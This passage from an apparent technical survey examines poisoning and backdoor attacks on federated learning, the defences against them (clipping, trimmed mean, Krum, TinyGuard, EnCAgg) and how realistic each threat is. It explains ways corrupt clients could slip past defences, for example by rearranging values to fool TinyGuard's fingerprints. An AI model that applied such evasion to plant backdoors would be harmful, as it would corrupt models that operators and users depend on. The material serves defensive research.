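The server can divide clients at random into groups of size s, run secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. This is bucketing, except that the server cannot see individual updates. Larger groups give more privacy but are more likely to include a corrupt client, which can distort the whole group's average. The table shows the expected share of groups with at least one corrupt client.

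| Corrupted fraction α | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A median can fail once half the groups contain a corrupt client. Bell and colleagues report that deployed systems need between 100 and 10,000 clients per sum for acceptable accuracy and privacy. With groups of 100, most groups are clean only if fewer than about 0.7% of clients are corrupt.

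The √m argument shows how much accuracy groups can recover for histograms. While few groups are spoiled, each group acts as one batch of sm samples, and a fraction of about sα of these batches is corrupt. The error is therefore of order

sα/√(sm) = α√(s/m).

This is √s times the error when the server sees every client. It is smaller than the pooled error, α, only if each group has fewer clients than each client has samples. Grouping phones by the hundred, with 20 samples on each phone, would give no improvement over a plain sum of valid histograms. For hospitals with 10,000 patients each, in groups of five, the error would be about 0.02α. But 50 hospitals form only ten groups, and five corrupt hospitals could corrupt half of them.

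Dividing clients into groups is more useful when model updates come without proofs of valid input, because a single client can then shift a plain sum to any value. Voting among models trained separately by each group also works when individual updates are hidden, because the server needs only each group's model.

Small groups weaken privacy in two ways. If the server places one honest client in a group with fake clients it controls, it can subtract their contributions from the group's sum and read the honest one. It can also isolate a client's contribution by comparing the sums of two groups that differ only in that client, if the data hasn't changed in between.

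### Trusted hardware

A secure processor can decrypt clients' contributions, run a program on them and release only the result. The program receives each contribution separately, so it could compute a median or run a filter with little more computation than usual. Clients have to trust the hardware's maker, and they need a way to confirm which program is running. A flaw in the processor or the program could expose many clients' data at once.

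The Gboard system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues described in 2026 works this way. Its training examples arrive grouped by phone, so it could also support the batch methods. Bell and colleagues note that secure aggregation was already in large-scale use for predictive typing by 2023. RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN are research systems that their designers tested on benchmarks.

### Clients that randomise their own data

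With local differential privacy, each client adds randomness to its data before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust the server or other clients. Changing a client's true data changes the probability of any given message by at most a factor of e^ε. Google and Apple have both collected statistics this way.

In randomised response, the simplest method, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 55% and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 55/45, or about e^0.2. If everyone's true answer is yes, 55% of the messages are yes, and if everyone's is no, 45% are. The server multiplies every deviation from 50% by ten to stretch this ten-point range to 0 to 100%.

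The server's correction for the randomisation also multiplies the effect of false messages by ten. Suppose the true share of yes answers is 50% and 1% of clients are corrupt. If the corrupt clients claim their answer is yes but randomise it honestly, the estimate rises to 50.5%. If they skip the randomisation and always send yes, it rises to 55%.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that every non-interactive protocol in which each client sends one message has this problem. Privacy requires that even large changes in people's data change the distribution of messages only slightly. An attacker that makes a similarly small change to the messages can therefore imitate a population with very different data. For yes-or-no questions, corrupt clients can shift the estimate by order α/ε, whereas lying about their data would shift it by only α.

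The problem is worse for large vocabularies. If each client holds one of k possible words, corrupt clients can shift the estimated distribution by order α√k/ε in L1 distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 10,000 and ε = 1, about 1% of clients could make the estimate useless. Cheu and colleagues give a protocol that nearly matches this limit, and show that other protocols with the same accuracy on honest data can be much easier to manipulate.

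Chhor and Sentenac (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy*, extend the analysis to batches. Honest clients randomise each of their m samples separately, and the adversary then replaces a fraction α of the batches. The best possible L1 error is of order

k/(ε√(mN)) + (α/ε)·√(k/m),

up to a factor of √log(1/α) in the second term. Their polynomial-time algorithm adapts Jain and Orlitsky's filter and needs a number of clients proportional to k.

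Batches of m samples still reduce the adversary's effect by a factor of √m, but privacy increases it by a factor of √k/ε, where k is the number of possible values and ε is the privacy parameter. The formula is the same as for batches of mε²/k samples without privacy. With ε = 1 and 100 possible values, a batch of 10,000 samples is equivalent to 100 samples without privacy. With 10,000 possible words, a batch of 100 is equivalent to a hundredth of one sample, and corrupting 10% of clients is enough to make the guarantee useless, ignoring constants.

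The privacy guarantee covers single samples. In Chhor and Sentenac's hospital example, each sample can be one patient's record, so the guarantee protects a patient. On a phone, all the samples belong to one person. For 100 independent samples, the guarantee for the whole batch weakens to a factor of e^(100ε).

The increase in the error depends on whether corrupt clients can change their messages after randomisation. Chhor and Sentenac cite work by Li and colleagues (2022) on estimating means and densities, in which the adversary could change only the raw data. The total error was then the sum of the errors due to privacy and corruption, and the ordinary private method was already robust. Cheu and colleagues therefore suggest verifying that each device runs the correct randomisation software, or using cryptographic methods that don't require each client to add so much noise.

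### What central differential privacy guarantees

In central differential privacy, a trusted server or protocol collects the contributions and adds noise to the result. Each client replaced can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so replacing b clients changes it by at most

e^(bε).

This limits what corrupt clients can achieve, whatever they send. Suppose an honest training run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. With ε = 1, a single corrupt client could raise this chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Ten could raise it to at most 2.2%, and for 14 the bound exceeds 100%.

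| Corrupt clients, b | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Largest factor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The guarantee depends on the number of corrupt clients, not their share, so at a fixed ε it weakens as the population grows if the corrupt share stays the same. But with more clients, the server can add more total noise for the same accuracy and so use a smaller ε. Kamath and colleagues turned robust algorithms into private ones, whereas this calculation derives robustness from privacy, and its guarantee is useful only when bε is small.

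The calculation also requires a limit on each contribution. The usual method clips every update to length C and adds enough noise to hide one update of that length. When the server does the clipping, corrupt clients can't avoid it. Under secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates, so a corrupt client can skip clipping and send an update thousands of times too long. The bound of e^(bε) then doesn't apply to that client unless it has to prove that its update is within the limit.

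## How serious poisoning is in realistic and deployed systems

Many poisoning experiments let the attacker control 20% or more of the clients. Whether an attacker could do this in practice depends on how many clients there are and how hard it is to corrupt one. The harm also depends on how often the server picks the corrupt clients.

### How often a corrupt client takes part

If 1% of a million phones are corrupt (10,000 devices) and the server picks 100 phones at random in each round, a round contains one corrupt phone on average. The probability that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table gives this probability for other corrupted fractions and round sizes. The last column uses 6,500 phones per round, as in the Japanese Gboard model.

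| Corrupted fraction α | Corrupt phones per million | 50 per round | 100 per round | 1,000 per round | 6,500 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 39% | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

These probabilities matter most for plain averaging, because one enormous update can ruin the model. A robust rule fails only if a round contains many corrupt phones. With α = 1% and 100 randomly selected phones per round, the chance that ten or more are corrupt is about one in 13 million. Even a rule that tolerates just under 10% corrupt phones would therefore almost never face too many in a round.

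Sampling gives no such protection to a small group of institutions. With ten hospitals, one bad hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round.

### The argument that production systems are already robust

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research on poisoning had greatly exaggerated the danger. They studied untargeted attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, and compared the assumptions in earlier studies with those they considered realistic.

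| | Earlier studies | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations |
| Clients in each round | All | A small share of devices, or all organisations |
| Corrupted fraction | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning |

They classify attackers by whether they can alter updates or only data, whether they can see the current model, and whether they act once or adapt during training. They consider only two of the eight combinations practical. In one, the attacker plants bad data on devices before training and never sees the model. In the other, the attacker breaks into devices, reads each model the server sends them, and adjusts the false updates as training proceeds. An attacker who has broken into a device has little reason to use the weaker methods.

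Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on the corrupted fraction mainly on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their operating systems, rent a botnet, or exploit a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware detection and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. The researchers point out that someone with this access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at the app's maker might control a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too.

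These limits are estimates based on surveys and discussions among experts, and the same percentage can mean very different costs for an attacker. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. For an app with a million users, 0.01% is only 100 phones, or $2,500, and even 1% would cost only $250,000. The argument is much stronger for the largest systems than for medium-sized ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator can already keep out fake clients.

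Their experiments used the datasets FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives accuracy with plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, α = 0.1% | Model poisoning, α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

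Elsewhere the paper gives the losses on FEMNIST as about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results for simple defences are clearer. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack in the realistic range lowered accuracy by more than about one point, and in most settings this was still true with 1% of clients corrupt. Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 5,000 rounds with model poisoning by 0.1% of clients, to see whether slow, repeated attacks would eventually succeed. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm clipping.

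They conclude that norm clipping, which takes about as much computation as plain averaging, is enough to protect production systems from untargeted attacks. Capping the number of examples each client may use also worked well against data poisoning.

### Why plain averaging looks safer than it is

The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they seem, because the model-poisoning attack can ruin the model as soon as the server picks a corrupt client. The attack does this by multiplying a harmful update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰. In the FEMNIST experiment, with 50 clients per round and α = 0.01%, the server would pick a corrupt client in one round in 200. A run of 500 rounds would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such round.

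The reported accuracy stays high because it is the highest accuracy the model reaches during training, which may come before the first attack. This measure is reasonable if the operator keeps earlier versions of the model and notices the collapse, but it doesn't show that training can continue under attack. With 6,500 phones per round, nearly half the rounds would include a corrupt phone, and the operator would have to keep starting again. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that model poisoning did more harm to plain averaging when the server picked more clients per round.

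Norm clipping removes this problem. Clipping each update to length C limits the corrupt clients' direct contributions to TαC. Over T = 3,000 rounds with α = 0.01%, this limit is only 0.3C, less than the length of one full update. With α = 1% it is 30C, which lets an attacker contribute much more.

The study doesn't cover backdoors, which can succeed with very few corrupt clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, a backdoor worked half the time when 0.01% of clients were corrupt, the fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

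### Later evaluations

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks under conditions meant to resemble real use. They simulated 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random each round. Clients had different data, some devices trained for less time, and some lost their connection. Between 1% and 10% of clients were corrupt, and the server used plain averaging. The researchers measured each attack's average success over the last tenth of the rounds, so that one lucky round would not count as a success.

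When clients were identical and reliable, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the dataset. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others had little success. On Purchase, one attack did well at a single corrupted fraction, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and the text datasets IMDB and AG News. Adding corrupt clients didn't reliably make an attack stronger.

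This study supports the view that idealised tests exaggerate the threat, but it shows that backdoors remain a danger when the server has no defence. It is an unfinished preprint and gives no results for untargeted attacks. Its lowest corrupted fraction, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning, so the two papers differ on what is realistic.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues may underestimate attackers in two ways. They argue that an attacker could hardly ever act in five rounds in a row, because one client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in five given rounds. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has at least one selected in 67% of rounds, and in all five given rounds about 13% of the time. They also rule out enlarged updates, arguing that these visibly damage the model, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues used them to insert backdoors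 without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed how 50 papers on defences had tested them:

- About 30% used only the MNIST digits, on which attacks do little harm even without a defence.
- About half gave clients similar data, which makes corrupt updates easier to spot.
- About 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs.
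- Only 24% simulated a large network of devices.
- Only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

Khan and colleagues also trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. The attack they tried had no effect, even with plain averaging. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, so the average user took part 0.22 times. Defences that judge a client by its earlier updates can't work when clients take part so rarely. One author of this paper also led the 2021 study, so the agreement between them is not fully independent.

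Researchers still disagree about which attacker to plan for. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a poisoning attack designed for realistic limits like those in the 2021 study, while *FedGuard* (2025) proposes a defence for systems where a very high share of clients is malicious. The XFED attack defeated several newer defences with 5% of clients corrupt, but that share is 500 times the 2021 study's limit for model poisoning.

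### What platforms and operators do

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use. Their examples of deployed federated learning were Gboard's word prediction, Apple's speech recognition for Siri, and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank.

Robust rules still seem uncommon, judging by the available software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms from companies and universities, and 11 of them offer no specific defence against poisoning. The other three are IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and an academic one called Flower. All three offer Krum, and Alibaba's platform and Flower also offer Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean. A company can add its own defence to any platform, and several of the 14 are only simulators, so the list doesn't show how well deployed systems are protected.

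Many operators may still have a useful defence, even if they don't describe it that way. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, and its central form usually includes norm clipping, the simple defence that worked in the 2021 experiments. Clipping limits corrupt clients only if the server clips the updates itself or can check that clients have done so.

In the newer Gboard system, phones upload training examples instead of updates, so a corrupt phone can only poison data. By the 2021 estimates, an attacker could corrupt ten times as many phones to poison data as to poison updates, but each would normally do much less harm. The operator can also limit how many examples it uses from each phone, which is harder when training happens on the phone.

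Both the 2021 and 2026 evaluations rest on costs and simulations, not recorded attacks against running systems. A lack of public reports would not prove that attacks are rare. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, and a backdoor would be even harder to notice.

Among institutions, deliberate attacks are probably less likely than mistakes such as coding errors, which contracts don't prevent. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning by banks and hospitals because these organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk criminal charges. They tested only data poisoning by an institution's customers or patients, which had no effect even with plain averaging, including when all the bad data went to a few of the 50 institutions.

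### How researchers test new defences in 2026

The review *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (September 2026) finds that studies still use such different data, attacks and measures that their methods are hard to compare. Three defences from 2026 illustrate the problem.

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reduces each client's update to a short list of statistics called a fingerprint. The fingerprint includes the update's length, each layer's share of that length, the mean and spread of the values, and the share of values close to zero. The server removes clients whose fingerprints are far from the median fingerprint and averages the remaining updates, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of clients.

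Most of the tests used 50 clients and two sets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Between 10% and 40% of clients were corrupt. The table gives average accuracy across four simple attacks when 20% of clients were corrupt: random noise, reversed signs, enlarged updates and wrong labels.

| Model and data | TinyGuard | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 96.7% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
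| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 79.0% | 78.2% | 49.5% |
| Small transformer, MNIST | 74.9% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Small transformer, Fashion-MNIST | 73.6% | 74.5% | 72.7% |

The trimmed mean, a much older rule, did about as well, so TinyGuard's main advantage would be speed. The results also vary between parts of the paper. Under the sign-reversal attack on MNIST, accuracy is 95.3% in the main comparison but 67.8% in a later test with the same numbers of honest and corrupt clients.

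Mahdavi and colleagues tested an attacker that knows the defence. It searches for an update whose fingerprint looks honest but whose direction is close to a harmful one. When the search prioritised looking honest, the cosine similarity with the harmful direction fell to 0.07, and they conclude that no attacker can be both hidden and effective. They measured only the similarity, not the damage to a trained model.

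Their conclusion is also wrong in general, because the fingerprint doesn't depend on the order of the values within a layer. A corrupt client can compute an honest update and then rearrange the values inside each layer, putting the largest ones where they do the most harm, without changing the fingerprint. The search didn't find this attack. If the values in each layer are spread symmetrically around zero, the rearranged update can even be the exact opposite of the honest one.

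*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others, so the corrupted fraction keeps changing. The server knows the identities of at least two honest clients. It projects every update onto the two directions in which updates vary most and looks for a dense cluster near the known honest clients. A generator then adds artificial points around the edge of the cluster, which helps to reconnect honest clients with unusual data to the cluster. The server averages only the real updates in the final cluster.

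The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the news recommendation dataset MIND, a wider range than TinyGuard's. The attackers also change their behaviour, which is more realistic than never changing it. But they don't know the aggregation rule, and an attacker that did could push the model in a direction that the server ignores. If 20% of clients shift their updates by a distance r in the same direction, they add 0.16r² to the variance along it. So if honest updates vary little in that direction, the shift can be almost 2.5 times the honest standard deviation along the second plotted direction before it appears in the plot.

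*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) divides the clients into separate pools, each of which trains a candidate model. Participants in a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central owner, choose the candidate with the best score on a public validation set, and the next round starts from that model. In tests on image classification with untargeted and backdoor attacks, the method was more robust than the rules it was compared with. Pools can also use robust rules internally, and the operator can change the scoring function to suit the expected attack.

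The system needs only one clean pool if the score exposes the corrupt ones. For example, with ten pools of ten clients and 10% of clients corrupt, each pool is clean with probability 35%, but at least one of the ten is clean about 99% of the time. However, a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged may not affect the score. If the score doesn't distinguish clean pools from corrupt ones, the system selects a pool with a corrupt client about 65% of the time. Each corrupt client in that pool then has a tenth of the weight in the new model, compared with a hundredth under plain averaging. The system also discards the work of the other nine pools in every round.

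Tests like these can show that a defence fails, since one successful attack is enough, and can compare the drawbacks of different rules. They can't show that a defence is safe against attacks designed for it. A simulation with 50 clients also can't represent a large phone network, because a single corrupt client makes α 2%, which is 200 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoning. It is closer to a group of hospitals, though hospitals hold far more varied data than small pictures of digits or clothes.

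### Fine-tuning large models and training on volunteers' machines

Federated fine-tuning adapts a large, already trained model to clients' data. To reduce communication, clients often leave the original parameters unchanged and train only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this approach on an image model with 22 million parameters, using adapters with 220,000 parameters. With 20% of clients corrupt, average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 69.9% for TinyGuard, 70.4% for the trimmed mean and 63.5% for Krum.

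Smaller updates make some of the more resource-intensive defences practical. A full covariance matrix for 22 million parameters would take up about 1.9 million gigabytes in 32-bit format, compared with about 190 gigabytes for the adapters. A server could therefore use spectral filtering on the adapters when the whole model is too large for it.

The TinyGuard experiment provides little evidence about language models, since it used an image classifier and no backdoor attack. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran text experiments that are closer to language models. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify film reviews and news articles, and several backdoors succeeded under the more realistic conditions. But testers have far more possible outputs to check for a backdoor in a language model, because it can produce any text, while a classifier chooses from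 a short list of labels.

Training on volunteers' machines weakens the main argument that poisoning is unrealistic. Volunteers already control their machines and the software on them, so an attacker who volunteers doesn't need to buy phones, break into them or hide from malware detection. If 200 honest volunteers each provide one machine and an attacker registers 50 more, the attacker controls 20% of the clients, so a test with 20% of clients corrupt is realistic for an open project of this size. The organisers can track the same machines over many rounds, which makes client momentum and reputation scores more useful than they are on phones, but the attacker can also take part in nearly every round.
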